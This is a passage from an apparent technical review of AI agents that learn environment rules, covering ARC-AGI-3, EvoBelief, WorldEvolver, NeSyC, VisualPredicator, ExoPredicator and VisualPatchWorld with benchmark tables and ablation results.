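Success on hidden games remains expensive. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted. Scores are lower in the foundation's competition, which limits hardware and time and allows no internet access. Tufa Labs won it with 72.56%, according to Faisal. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. That entry's agents use an open model and keep confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses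 and useful scripts in files.

### Many mechanics in one world

The best language-model agents can now learn several mechanics together. They complete nearly all of the later levels of ARC-AGI-3, which combine mechanics by design, and usually take fewer actions than people. WALL-E 2.0's results in Mars and the procedural tasks in Hero's Journey suggest that agents break down when they have to do this, but that no longer holds for language-model agents in general.

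The new results don't show why the older agents failed, because better models and better harnesses arrived together and Zeng and colleagues did not test Schema in Mars. In the AR25 example, a repair to one part of the program broke another part. This suggests that interacting rules still cause errors, but that replaying the whole record lets a capable model find and fix them.

ARC-AGI-3 also makes it easier to learn many mechanics than Mars does. It starts with an easy level and adds complications later, so an agent can often test a new mechanic against a program that already explains the earlier ones. In Mars, all the altered rules apply from the first step. ARC-AGI-3 leaves out familiar objects, so an agent that does well there may still be slow to give up a false belief about the cows in Mars.

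All three sets of games take place in discrete steps, and ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and no randomness. Schema depends on this because its program, like WorldCoder's, makes one prediction for each action. If a creature moved at random, the harness would keep discarding plans that were still good.

The harness also detects a wrong prediction only after the agent has acted. In ARC-AGI-3, the agent can then restart the level and lose only some efficiency. In the Mars world where water is fatal, the first wrong prediction about water would end the episode.

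## Rules that must be confirmed and can be withdrawn: EvoBelief

After one marker turned a symbol blue, Schema's agent added the change to its program and began planning with it. *EvoBelief* describes an agent that waits longer. A new rule starts as a hypothesis, and the agent cannot plan with it until the rule has held again in another episode and with another object. If later evidence contradicts the rule, the harness can withdraw it. The language model stays frozen, and ordinary code determines which rules the agent may use.

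### From hypothesis to rule

A hypothesis has the form

C ∧ A ⇒ Y

A hypothesis is a claim that action A produces the observable consequence Y when condition C holds. A can also be a measurement or a procedure of several steps. The harness stores each hypothesis with its scope, a way to test it and a record of the evidence. The agent starts with no hypotheses and forms one when a prediction turns out wrong, or when it lacks a fact that would change its next decision. If a wrong prediction has several possible explanations, the harness can keep them all until a test distinguishes between them.

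A hypothesis becomes a rule when its supporting observations S meet three thresholds:

N_ep(S) ≥ τ_ep, N_bind(S) ≥ τ_bind and N_test(S) ≥ τ_test

The three N's count the different episodes, bindings and independent tests in S. A binding is the particular object or objects that fill the rule's variables. The harness carries a rule over to other episodes only if the rule has support from at least two bindings in at least two episodes, and some of that support is independent of any decision the hypothesis influenced. All readings from one experimental design count as a single test. The event that suggested the hypothesis is never enough by itself. WALL-E, by contrast, selects rules by the past errors they correct, which can include the errors that prompted them.

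In WorldEvolver, the main baseline, a language model writes a rule in English after a wrong prediction (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*). The rule enters the world model's prompt immediately, with an evidence score of 1. Each later observation that supports or contradicts the rule raises or lowers its score by 1 divided by the number of rules, and the rule is removed from the prompt when its score reaches 0. With 20 rules in memory, a false rule would need 20 more contradictions than confirmations to be removed.

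WorldEvolver also retrieves similar past transitions, which improve its predictions more than its rules do. In one ALFWorld test, a Gemma model predicted 3.6% of observations exactly without help, 7.5% with rules, 47.2% with past transitions and 52.9% with both.

### Narrowing, demoting and retiring

When a counterexample arrives, EvoBelief's harness narrows the rule to the scope that the remaining evidence supports and checks the thresholds again. Suppose an agent has a rule about heating food, supported by three episodes with bread, a potato and an egg. If the rule then fails for eggs, the harness can keep it for bread and potatoes. If it also fails for potatoes, only the bread episode still supports it, and the harness demotes the rule. The agent can no longer use it, but the harness keeps the evidence and can restore the rule if new support arrives. The harness retires a rule when repeated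 counterexamples leave it with no support.

A test is inconclusive, and counts neither for nor against the rule, if the rule's condition was not shown to hold or the outcome was not visible. The harness also ignores interface errors, such as a command it could not read.

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to keep this accounting outside the language model. It examined 100 cases in ALFWorld where an agent had overlooked what it had just observed, and estimated the agent's beliefs from the probabilities the agent gave to "yes" and "no" when asked about the relevant fact. The agents formed a wrong expectation after acting, and on average they still held it after reading the observation that contradicted it.

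### When the agent may experiment

Ordinary play sometimes tests a hypothesis without extra actions, but an experiment uses actions from the same budget as the task. The harness therefore allows an experiment only if at least two plausible outcomes would lead to different next actions and no existing rule or visible information already answers the question. The agent must also be able to set up the experiment within limits on the number of experiments and steps per episode.

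Before the experiment runs, the harness sets which results would support or refute each rival hypothesis. One result can then support one hypothesis and count against another. If all the hypotheses predict the same result, that result supports none of them.

### Bread, lettuce and a mug

In ALFWorld, the agent learned only from ordinary play, without running experiments. In a run with Claude Haiku 4.5, it handled bread in task 74 and formed the rule that cooling an object with the fridge makes it cool if the agent is holding the object and standing at the open fridge. At that point the rule had only one binding, bread. The agent saw the same result with lettuce in task 76. The rule then had support from two objects in two episodes, so the harness let the agent apply it to objects in general.

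Task 79 was to put a cool mug in a cabinet. The agent was holding a mug at a countertop, with the fridge across the kitchen. A control agent without learned rules predicted that it could cool the mug from there. It tried, read "Nothing happens", and had not recovered by the 50-decision limit. EvoBelief's rule predicted that cooling would have no effect because the agent was not at the fridge. The EvoBelief agent walked to the fridge, cooled the mug and finished the task in ten decisions.

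Bread and lettuce are both foods, so the evidence did not strictly cover mugs. Two examples show that the effect doesn't depend on bread, but not how far it extends. In the same run, 88% of the agent's rule-based decisions similarly involved a type of object missing from the evidence that had formed the rule.

A rule can also keep a condition it doesn't need. The published trace contains no command to open the fridge, so either the fridge was already open or cooling works without opening it. More support would not remove an unneeded condition that happened to hold every time.

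Another rule was too broad because it predicted that going to any container reveals what is inside, even a closed one. Over four runs in ALFWorld, rules changed 1,115 decisions, and 199 of these left the agent in front of a closed container. The harness recorded these outcomes as inconclusive because the agent could not see the contents, so they did not count against the rule, although they were the evidence that could have narrowed it to open containers.

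An agent must also decide how broadly to apply a lesson when the lesson comes from a person. In an example from *CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a robot puts a glass beside a laptop near the edge of a table, and someone objects. The person could be objecting to the glass being near the laptop or near the edge. CRAFT relies on memory in nearly identical situations. In other situations, it weights memory and broader rules by how well each predicted earlier feedback, instead of requiring a fixed number of confirmations. In simulation, it asked fewer questions than language-model agents with lasting memory, but some of those agents made fewer mistakes, and succeeded more often after the requirements changed.

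### Results with and without memory

The control agent uses the same language model and makes the same initial predictions as EvoBelief, but no learned rule can affect its choices. In half of the runs, every agent also had a transition memory, which added at most four similar transitions from earlier episodes to the prompt. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, with one attempt per task.

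| Agent | ALFWorld, Haiku 4.5 | ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 | ScienceWorld, Haiku 4.5 | ScienceWorld, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 33.6 | 46.3 | 55.6 | 41.1 |
| Control | 42.5 | 44.8 | 46.7 | 53.3 |
| WorldEvolver | 35.1 | 61.9 | 52.2 | 65.6 |
| EvoBelief | 66.4 | 76.1 | 64.4 | 71.1 |
| ReAct with memory | 45.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 46.7 |
| Control with memory | 57.5 | 55.2 | 47.8 | 58.9 |
| WorldEvolver with memory | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.4 | 67.8 |
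| EvoBelief with memory | 68.7 | 76.9 | 68.9 | 72.2 |

With Haiku 4.5 and no memory, EvoBelief solved 34 ALFWorld tasks that the control failed, and failed two that the control solved. Memory reduced EvoBelief's lead over the control from 23.9 to 11.2 percentage points with Haiku 4.5, and from 31.3 to 21.6 with GPT-5.4. EvoBelief gained little from memory in ALFWorld, which suggests that the examples in memory and the rules supply much of the same information.

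EvoBelief's lead over WorldEvolver is less secure. With GPT-5.4 and memory, it was 4.5 points in ALFWorld, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.0 to 12.7. In ScienceWorld, three of the four leads could easily be due to chance. WorldEvolver also had only one attempt per task, whereas Zhang and colleagues originally counted a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. In one of their own ScienceWorld tests, the agent solved 23.3% of tasks on the first attempt and 45.6% within five.

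Learned rules explain only part of the result in ScienceWorld. With GPT-5.4 and no memory, 36 of 236 hypotheses became rules, and these guided just 14 decisions in 90 tasks. EvoBelief solved 16 more tasks than the control, so the rules could not account for the whole difference even if each of those decisions had turned a separate failure into a success. The agent also used 424 steps for experiments, which the control did not run. EvoBelief also has built-in safeguards for task milestones and irreversible steps, which may have contributed if the control lacked them.

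### A key that stops working

MiniGrid tests whether the agent can cope with drift. The agent has 24 steps to find the right key, open a locked door and lift a box in the next room. For the first 20 episodes only the blue key opens the door, and for the next 20 only the green key does. The agent is not told about the change. A red key matches the colour of the door but never opens it.

In the first of three versions, only the key changes. In the "shut door" version, the agent can lift the box only with the door closed behind it and its hands empty. In the "two-step door" version, the key only unlocks the door, and the agent must then operate the door again with empty hands to open it. The table shows the percentage of episodes solved before and after the switch, all with Haiku 4.5.

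| Version | Control, before / after | WorldEvolver, before / after | EvoBelief, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key change only | 48.3 / 50.0 | 20.0 / 26.7 | 83.3 / 78.3 |
| Shut door | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 61.7 / 95.0 |
| Two-step door | 1.7 / 0.0 | 6.7 / 16.7 | 78.3 / 81.7 |

EvoBelief did better after the switch in the shut-door version because the agent had spent many of its early episodes on experiments. The agent still needed to shut the door and empty its hands, so it had to relearn only the key.

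The results in the last two rows come from layouts the researchers had used while developing the system. On new layouts of those two versions, EvoBelief solved 69.6% of episodes and the control solved 1.3%. EvoBelief's success rate on the new layouts rose from 63.3% before the switch to 75.8% after it.

One run of the shut-door version shows a rule being replaced. In episode 5, an experiment confirmed that the blue key opens the door. This rule ignored whether the door was already open, and the harness retired it within three decisions. A new rule in episode 6 required the door to be locked, but also included the positions of the other keys, which don't affect the door. It guided the agent's plans until episode 20. It failed at the first decision in episodes 21 and 22, and the harness then set aside the evidence from before the switch. The agent succeeded again in episode 24, using experiments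 and the model's own suggestions. In episode 26, an experiment confirmed the rule for the green key.

### What the ablations support

The researchers tested EvoBelief with parts removed in the shut-door and two-step versions. They used two sets of layouts, so each altered system should be compared with the complete system on the same set.

| Layouts | System | Before the switch | After the switch |
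|---|---|---|---|
| Development | No experiments | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Development | No learned rules in the planner | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Development | Complete EvoBelief | 70.0% | 88.3% |
| Ablation | Rules learned but never used in plans | 50.0% | 64.2% |
| Ablation | Rules used after a single observation | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| Ablation | Complete EvoBelief | 61.7% | 77.5% |

Without experiments, the agent almost never succeeded. Experiments can also make progress on the task, since testing a key can leave the door open. This is why the agent still solved 57% of episodes overall when it could not carry out any plan based on its rules.

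Letting the agent use a rule after one observation made almost no difference to overall success (68.3%, compared with 69.6%). EvoBelief reports this as a null result and points out that MiniGrid is deterministic, so a single observation is usually reliable. The evidence supports experimenting and replacing rules that fail, but it doesn't show that waiting for independent confirmation improves success.

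### Finding the law of a reactor

*DISCOVERYWORLD* (Jansen, Côté and colleagues, 2024) presents a text-based world of scientific problems. In its Reactor Lab, the agent measures crystals with several instruments, works out which property determines their resonance frequency, and tunes a reactor for a new crystal. The frequency is a linear function of that property at the Normal level and a quadratic function at the Challenge level.

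EvoBelief fits several candidate laws to the measurements and tests them on further crystals. Each task is one long episode, so the requirement for two episodes can't apply. Instead, a law must correctly predict the frequency of a crystal the agent has not yet tried, with the prediction fixed in advance. In one task, the agent found

f = 105.00t + 95.96

where f is the frequency in hertz and t the crystal's temperature. For a crystal with a temperature of 17.81, the law predicted about 1,966 Hz, and the reactor started at that setting. The agent then used the law to tune the target reactor.

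With GPT-5.4, EvoBelief completed 10 of 12 tasks at the Normal level (83.3%) and 7 of 12 at the Challenge level (58.3%). ReAct, WorldEvolver and Hypothesizer (an agent that comes with DiscoveryWorld) completed none. In tests by Jansen and colleagues, human scientists completed 60% and 33%, though on different instances of the task. EvoBelief uses ordinary code to calculate the coefficients, while the baselines leave this to the language model. Its lead over the baselines may therefore come as much from the fitting code as from the way it confirms its hypotheses.

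EvoBelief's experiments could take up to 208 of the 320 actions allowed, but they saved effort overall. At the Normal level, EvoBelief used 2,026 actions and 2,744 model calls in total, while ReAct, which kept trying without success, used 3,839 actions and 19,559 calls.

Random background radiation caused five of the seven failures by disturbing the readings in tasks where the relevant property was radiation. EvoBelief confirmed no law in any of those five tasks, but it completed 17 of the 19 tasks without this noise.

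In Plant Nutrients, another set of DiscoveryWorld tasks, the agent has to find which soil nutrients make a seed grow. EvoBelief completed none of the six pilot tasks, although it had found rules that fitted the hidden ones. In some cases it retired a correct rule because it saw no plant in correctly treated soil, but the soil may have contained no seed. The rules also covered only the soil settings, so they didn't help the agent with the planting.

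The researchers changed the system so that a missing plant counts against a rule only after the agent has planted a seed and waited long enough. On new tasks, EvoBelief completed 75.0% at the Normal level and 83.3% at the Challenge level, compared with 50.0% and 75.0% for the best baselines. With 12 tasks per level, these differences could be due to chance. EvoBelief was clearly better at stating the rule, scoring 75.0% at Normal and 33.3% at Challenge, while no baseline scored above 16.7% at either level.

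### Random outcomes and unnoticed changes

Counting confirmations works poorly when outcomes are random. An action that succeeds 60% of the time has a 36% chance of succeeding twice in a row, which could be enough to confirm a rule that it always works. The next failure would then count as a counterexample even though the environment had not changed. EvoBelief acknowledges that random outcomes need statistical tests. The fitted weights in PoE-World and OneLife are one alternative to counting.

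Statistical tests can require many more actions. Yin and Du (2026), in *GLOVE*, describe a system that repeats an action when its outcome no longer matches the agent's memory. They show that the following number of trials is enough:

α ≥ 2(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

K is the number of possible outcomes, ε is the permitted total error across the estimated probabilities, and δ is the chance of exceeding it. For two outcomes, estimating each probability to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 220 trials by this formula. If the outcome is always the same, one trial is enough.

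Yin and Du also show how an agent can miss a change. In a grid game, moving down led into a hole at first but later became safe. An agent that kept only the latest result for each move never chose "down" in the 381 actions after the second change, so it never found out that the move was safe. EvoBelief could have the same problem, because it doesn't allow an experiment when a rule already answers the question. In MiniGrid it avoided the problem only because the blue key stopped working, which alerted the agent.

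Waiting for a rule to fail is also risky when the failure can't be undone. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, changed the data in simulated apps between an agent's sessions. For example, a phone number might now belong to someone else, so an agent relying on memory would pay a stranger. With ordinary memory, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 18.4% after the changes, and the agent acted on the wrong target 143 times. When the harness first checked the facts behind each memory, accuracy fell only from 80.7% to 70.6%, and the agent acted on the wrong target once. These memories concern facts, not how the environment works, but an agent could similarly check a rule's assumptions before a risky action.

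### How much the agent learns by itself

EvoBelief depends on preparation for each environment. In ALFWorld, MiniGrid and ScienceWorld, code, rather than the language model, derives the rules from transitions recorded in a fixed format. DiscoveryWorld has its own code for fitting laws. The researchers set these formats before the evaluation, so the agent could not learn a mechanic that doesn't fit them, however much evidence it collected. WorldCoder and Schema leave more of this work to the language model.

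All four environments are also text-based, and the language models tested are no longer the strongest available. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, gave ten models the same 157 household, navigation and science tasks with a minimal harness, and success rates ranged from 19.1% to 80.3%. With a stronger model, the control would probably make fewer of the mistakes that EvoBelief's rules correct in ALFWorld, but it would still have to discover hidden facts such as which key works.

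## Rules for robots that act on what they see: NeSyC and VisualPredicator

In a text world such as ALFWorld, the agent reads that it has picked up a mug. A robot receives camera images and sensor readings that aren't labelled "holding", so it has to decide which facts to look for and how to recognise them before it can state a rule about them.

Suppose a robot arm has to fill a cup from a jug of coffee. Pouring works if the gripper is holding the jug and the jug has coffee in it. Researchers call a yes-or-no fact about particular objects, such as Holding(robot, jug), a predicate. Without a test for holding, the robot can't distinguish a gripper closed around the handle from one resting beside it, so it can't explain why one pour worked and another failed. If the test is often wrong, even the correct rule will seem to fail. A pour can therefore fail because the robot got a fact wrong, which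 is a failure of perception, or because it generalised wrongly from the facts, which is a failure of induction. An observer who sees only the failed pour can't tell which error caused it.

### Learning rules from a given list of predicates

Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *NESYC*, supply the predicates and leave the agent to learn the rules. Their system, NeSyC, gives a frozen language model a list of predicates such as "holding", "at" and "openable", and tells it to use only those. The model translates each observation into these terms and proposes rules about when an action is possible. In this notation, the free-hand rule is

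:- action(pick_up(_, _), T), holding(_, T)

It forbids any pick-up at time T if the agent is holding something at that time. Each underscore stands for any object or place.

A solver, which is an ordinary program for logical reasoning, then checks each proposed set of rules against the recorded actions and gives it the score

α · TPR − (1 − α) · FPR

TPR is the share of successful actions that the rules allow, and FPR is the share of failed actions that they allow. Actions from the current environment can count for more than older ones. The language model gets the score as feedback and revises the rules for a fixed number of rounds.

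WALL-E deletes a rule after one mistake, but NeSyC can keep a set of rules that conflicts with some of the record, which helps when the record contains errors. In one ALFWorld test, Choi and colleagues mislabelled whether some actions had worked, and NeSyC still solved 90.9% of tasks, the same as with correct labels. CLMASP, a planner that relies on rules written by experts, fell from 97.0% to 69.7% when its knowledge was similarly noisy.

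This tolerance also lets through many actions that fail. With GPT-4o, the final rules allowed 95.5% of the actions that worked but blocked only 45.5% of those that failed. The published scores fit an α of about 0.9, which would explain the imbalance, because the solver would then give far more weight to allowing good actions than to blocking bad ones. Other rules are too strict. One printed set for ALFWorld includes the constraint that the agent can't pick up an object it isn't already holding.

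Monitoring catches some of the remaining errors. The solver plans a sequence of actions that the rules allow, and after each action the language model judges whether it worked. If the action failed, the harness adds the new transitions to the record and revises the rules before the agent continues.

### From one grip to two

A real robot arm had to clear a desk and complete the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which discs go onto poles. At first, NeSyC's rule was to grasp all cylindrical objects with a "power" grip, near the edge. This rule failed at the eighth step, when the robot tried to grasp a disc. NeSyC then restricted the power grip to cylindrical objects that are not disc-shaped, and added a rule that disc-shaped ones need a "precision" grip, near the centre. With these rules the robot finished the task.

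Each of the new rules is narrower than the old one, but together they handle more objects correctly. The agent needed a predicate for "disc-shaped" to make this revision. Without one, it could have recorded the failure but not described what was different about the disc.

Choi and colleagues measured this growth in coverage over eight phases of learning. The agent solved 38.3% of new ALFWorld tasks with the rules from the first phase and 91.5% with those from the last. In RLBench, which simulates a robot arm, the figure rose from 23.8% to 93.9%.

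### When the environment changes during a task

The main tests used ALFWorld, a second simulated household called VirtualHome, a simplified Minecraft and RLBench. NeSyC started with 5 to 15 expert episodes in each. In the "static" setting, nothing changes unexpectedly. In the "low" setting, objects change state or place during the episode. In the "high" setting, goals and the preconditions of actions can change as well, which is a form of drift. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in each setting.

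| Environment | AutoGen | CLMASP | NeSyC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 58.5 / 51.2 / 30.9 | 88.5 / 58.8 / 23.8 | 82.9 / 78.9 / 70.7 |
| VirtualHome | 44.3 / 43.2 / 18.9 | 76.4 / 28.9 / 0.0 | 82.3 / 79.6 / 77.5 |
| Minecraft | 51.1 / 33.3 / 25.6 | 94.4 / 52.2 / 48.9 | 92.2 / 91.1 / 87.8 |
| RLBench | 43.3 / 23.3 / 21.7 | 94.5 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 85.5 / 81.5 / 79.0 |

AutoGen, in which several language-model agents cooperate, was the strongest baseline without a logical solver. Expert rules outperformed NeSyC's learned rules in three of the four static environments, but NeSyC's performance dropped much less when the environment changed.

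Rule revision is probably not the main reason. About three-quarters of CLMASP's average fall happened between the static and low settings, where the preconditions stay the same, so the expert rules should still have held. The fall seems to have come mostly from plans that no longer matched the objects' positions and states. NeSyC checks the state after every action and can replan without changing any rule.

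When Choi and colleagues had the language model plan by itself instead of using the solver, success in ALFWorld's high setting fell from 70.7% to 17.1%.

### Inventing the predicates

In *VisualPredicator* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), the agent also invents its own predicates. The robot starts with skills that people programmed, such as picking, placing and pouring, and with a list of objects and their positions. A vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, writes each predicate as a short Python function.

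The function that determines whether the robot is holding a block first checks a sensor in the gripper. If the fingers are open, it returns "false" without using the camera. Otherwise it crops the image to the robot and the block and sends it to the vision-language model for an answer. The model also receives the previous image and the last action, because the arm may hide the place where the fingers meet the block.

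Other predicates combine existing ones. In the Balance task, a machine switches on only if both sides of a scale carry the same number of blocks, and the robot isn't told this. The system invented one predicate that is true when the two sides carry equal numbers of blocks, and another that is true when a block is on a plate, either directly or on top of other blocks.

The robot starts with nearly empty action rules. For example, it may assume that pouring always fills a cup. It plans on these optimistic assumptions, as WorldCoder does, then tries the plans and records which actions fail. The vision-language model then compares images taken before successful and failed attempts and proposes predicates that might tell them apart. It also proposes predicates to describe what an action changed. The harness keeps the set that best predicts which actions will work, with a small penalty for each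 extra predicate.

The same preference for simplicity applies to preconditions. In training, the robot fills only one cup, and before every successful pour the jug might have coffee in it and the robot might have put it in the machine. An earlier learning method kept every condition shared by the successes. A robot using it would return the jug to the machine before filling each further cup, which nearly doubles the length of the plan. VisualPredicator drops the machine condition because whether the jug has coffee in it is enough to separate pours that fill a cup from pours that don't.

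### Tests with more objects

Liang and colleagues tested VisualPredicator in five simulated environments, on tasks with more objects than those in training. The robot trained on 5 to 20 tasks and could try up to 8 plans per task in each round, or up to 100 in the Coffee environment. One Coffee run began with 800 failed plans and had none after eight rounds. By then, the system had chosen 9 predicates from 46 candidates.

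The table shows the percentage of new tasks solved. The version with "object features only" could not ask the vision-language model questions about images or build predicates from other predicates.

| Task | Training | Test | VisualPredicator | Object features only | Hand-written predicates and rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover targets with blocks | 2 blocks | 3 blocks | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
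| Build towers | 3–4 blocks | 5–6 blocks | 96.0 | 7.2 | 94.0 |
| Cover targets, some blocks too heavy | 2 blocks | 3 blocks | 97.0 | 46.0 | 100.0 |
| Coffee | 1 cup | 2–3 cups | 65.3 | 68.0 | 99.3 |
| Balance | 2 or 4 blocks | 4 or 6 blocks | 100.0 | 20.0 | 100.0 |

Liang and colleagues describe the success rates as near-perfect, which is true of every kind of task except Coffee, where the system solved about two-thirds. Being able to ask about images did not help there. The researchers also supplied the predicate for whether the jug was full, because the vision-language model could not reliably detect this.

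One possible cause appears in the printed rules, which include four versions of pouring, all of which require the robot to be holding a full jug. In three of them the robot is no longer holding the jug afterwards, and in the fourth it still is. The vision-language model may have labeled similar images differently, so that the learning procedure treated one effect as several. If the planner uses a rule in which the robot loses the jug after every pour, it will have more trouble with three cups than with one.

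### Processes that continue without the robot

Rules like these assume that an action has its effect at once. But a coffee machine takes time to fill a jug after the robot switches it on, and the robot could do something else meanwhile. Liang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *ExoPredicator*, add rules for such processes. Each one has starting conditions, conditions that must hold throughout, an effect, a probability distribution for the delay, and a weight for how reliably the effect follows. One learned rule is

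JugInMachine(jug), MachineOn(machine) → JugFilled(jug), after about 17 time steps

If the robot removes the jug too early, the process stops. When the robot has nothing useful to do, the planner can have it wait and skip ahead to the next predicted change.

To learn these rules, the harness splits the record at every change in the predicates, discards changes that the robot's own actions explain, and groups the rest by effect. A language model proposes a few sets of conditions for each group, and the harness uses a statistical score to pick the set that best balances fit and simplicity. Without the language model, the harness could have to choose among as many as 2⁵⁰ sets for one process.

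The system learned from one or two demonstrations and at most three rounds of eight practice attempts. On new tasks with more objects, it solved nearly all of those involving coffee, falling dominoes or a ball blown by fans, and over 80% of those that required boiling water or watering plants from a jug of the right colour. The delays were essential, since a planner solved almost nothing when Liang and colleagues gave it hand-written rules but the same delay for every process.

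In the boiling task, water spills if the tap runs with no jug under it or with a full jug under it. The system learned only the first case. Its learning method allows at most one process for each effect, so it can't have two rules for spilling. A single predicate covering both cases would solve this, and the hand-written version has one, but the prompt for inventing predicates tells the model to avoid "or". Together, these restrictions made the correct rule hard to learn, however many spills the robot observed.

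### Continuous motion and contact

A rule about movement can have the right form and still predict badly if its numbers are wrong. For an arm with two links, the horizontal position of the fingertip is

x = x₀ + l₁ cos θ₁ + l₂ cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

where x₀ is the position of the base, l₁ and l₂ are the lengths of the links, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles of the joints. A language model may know this formula, but it can't know the lengths.

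*VisualPatchWorld* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) separates finding the form of a law from fitting its constants. A language model writes six programs that differ in the form of the law, with named constants in place of fixed numbers. A numerical method fits the constants to recorded movements, and the harness keeps the program that best predicts five steps ahead on separate recordings. The agent doesn't explore, since all the recordings come from expert demonstrations. In one run, the language model initially set both link lengths to 1.0, and fitting brought them to within 3% of the true 0.12 metres.

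Fitting can't supply a formula that a program lacks. Bai and Xiong adapted six earlier methods to these tasks, including WorldCoder and PoE-World. None of the programs that ran for the arm used sines or cosines, and most treated the fingertip as a point that moves freely. Qwen3-Coder, one of the three models tested with VisualPatchWorld, also never proposed the right formula. Its success rate was 16.4%, the same as that of a program that predicts that nothing ever moves. The researchers then had the model write a general list of 24 physical mechanisms before it saw the task. With this list in the prompt, it proposed the formula and its success rate rose to 84.4%.

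Rare events cause trouble here too, as the tiebreak did in Aguilar Martín's board game. The arm's elbow can't bend beyond a certain angle, but the recordings seldom reach it. Two programs had the same formula, almost the same constants and nearly equal prediction errors, but only one included the limit. With the other program, the planner chose angles that the arm could not reach. Adding the limit to that program raised its success to the maximum.

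Contact is harder still. In PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, no program written in a single call to a language model moved the block usefully. Bai and Xiong added a revision stage in which the model first writes a general contact program and debugs it on invented scenes, checking, for example, that solid objects don't overlap and that an off-centre push turns a block the right way. A separate procedure works out the block's shape and the pusher's movement from the recordings. With the strongest language model, average success rose from 12.8% to 92.3%, compared with 96.8% for a planner using the true simulator.

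A high success rate can also hide a wrong rule. In an earlier experiment, the programs had the wrong law for how the pusher moves, and the fitted contact constants compensated for the error. In one run the friction came out negative. The programs still succeeded 80.0% of the time. When the researchers supplied the correct pusher law but left the contact rules unchanged, success dropped to 52.0%. An agent that judged each repair by its immediate effect would have rejected this correct one.

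### Separating perception from induction

VisualPatchWorld also gives the clearest test of which part fails, because the same program can run on the simulator's true state or on facts extracted from images. The table shows one language model's success rates after the revision stage. In Two-room, a point moves through a doorway; in Reacher, the two-link arm reaches for a target; and in Cube, a gripper moves a cube.

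| Facts used to fit the program | Facts used to act | Two-room | Reacher | Cube | PushT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state | True state | 94.4 | 100.0 | 80.8 | 89.6 |
| True state | Images, first method | 94.8 | 54.8 | 50.0 | 84.0 |
| True state | Images, improved method | 94.8 | 100.0 | 80.8 | 84.0 |
| Images, improved method | Images, improved method | 94.8 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 75.6 |

The second row uses the same programs as the first, so the losses in Reacher and Cube come from errors in perception. The first image method often mistook which way the elbow was bent, and it assumed that the cube never left the table. Correcting these errors restored the full success rate without any change to the programs. The same language model's program for PushT had a 0.0% success rate before revision even when given the true state, so that failure came from induction.

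The improved methods are tailored to these scenes. They rely on known colours and, for Cube, on a small neural network trained on 50 episodes. When Bai and Xiong had a vision-language model describe PushT images instead, it usually identified the objects and their relations correctly, but the positions it gave were off by 236 pixels on average, compared with 1.8 for the specialised method.

The other robot systems show both kinds of failure, though less clearly. For the task with heavy blocks, VisualPredicator proposed the right predicates, "is wood" and "is metal", but the vision-language model could not tell the materials apart in the simulated images. Switching to black and white blocks did not help, so the researchers finally used red and green ones. They expect better results on real photographs, and vision-language models have improved since 2024.

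In the ExoPredicator experiments, Liang and colleagues gave VisualPredicator all the predicates it needed, but it still did poorly because its rules had no delays and could not express the conditions for most background processes. ExoPredicator's own results provide little evidence about perception, since it read the objects' features directly from the simulator.

### How little of this has run on real robots

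VisualPredicator, ExoPredicator and VisualPatchWorld ran only in simulation. *From Pixels to Predicates* (Athalye, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method for learning action rules over visual predicates and includes some real-world deployment. NeSyC's physical tests used one robot arm, an overhead camera and a tabletop of cups, discs, poles and boxes. An existing object detector located the objects, and people had programmed the basic movements, so the learned rules determined only which movement to use and how to grip.

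Those tests compared kinds of feedback after an action. When the language model judged only whether the action had worked, the robot completed 22.2% of tasks in the static setting and 11.1% when objects changed. When the model also described what had happened, the rates rose to 66.6% and 44.4%. With descriptions from a person, they were 77.8% and 55.6%. Choi and colleagues don't state the number of trials, but every rate is a multiple of one-ninth, which suggests nine per condition. If so, the robot completed one more task in each setting with the person's descriptions than with the model's.
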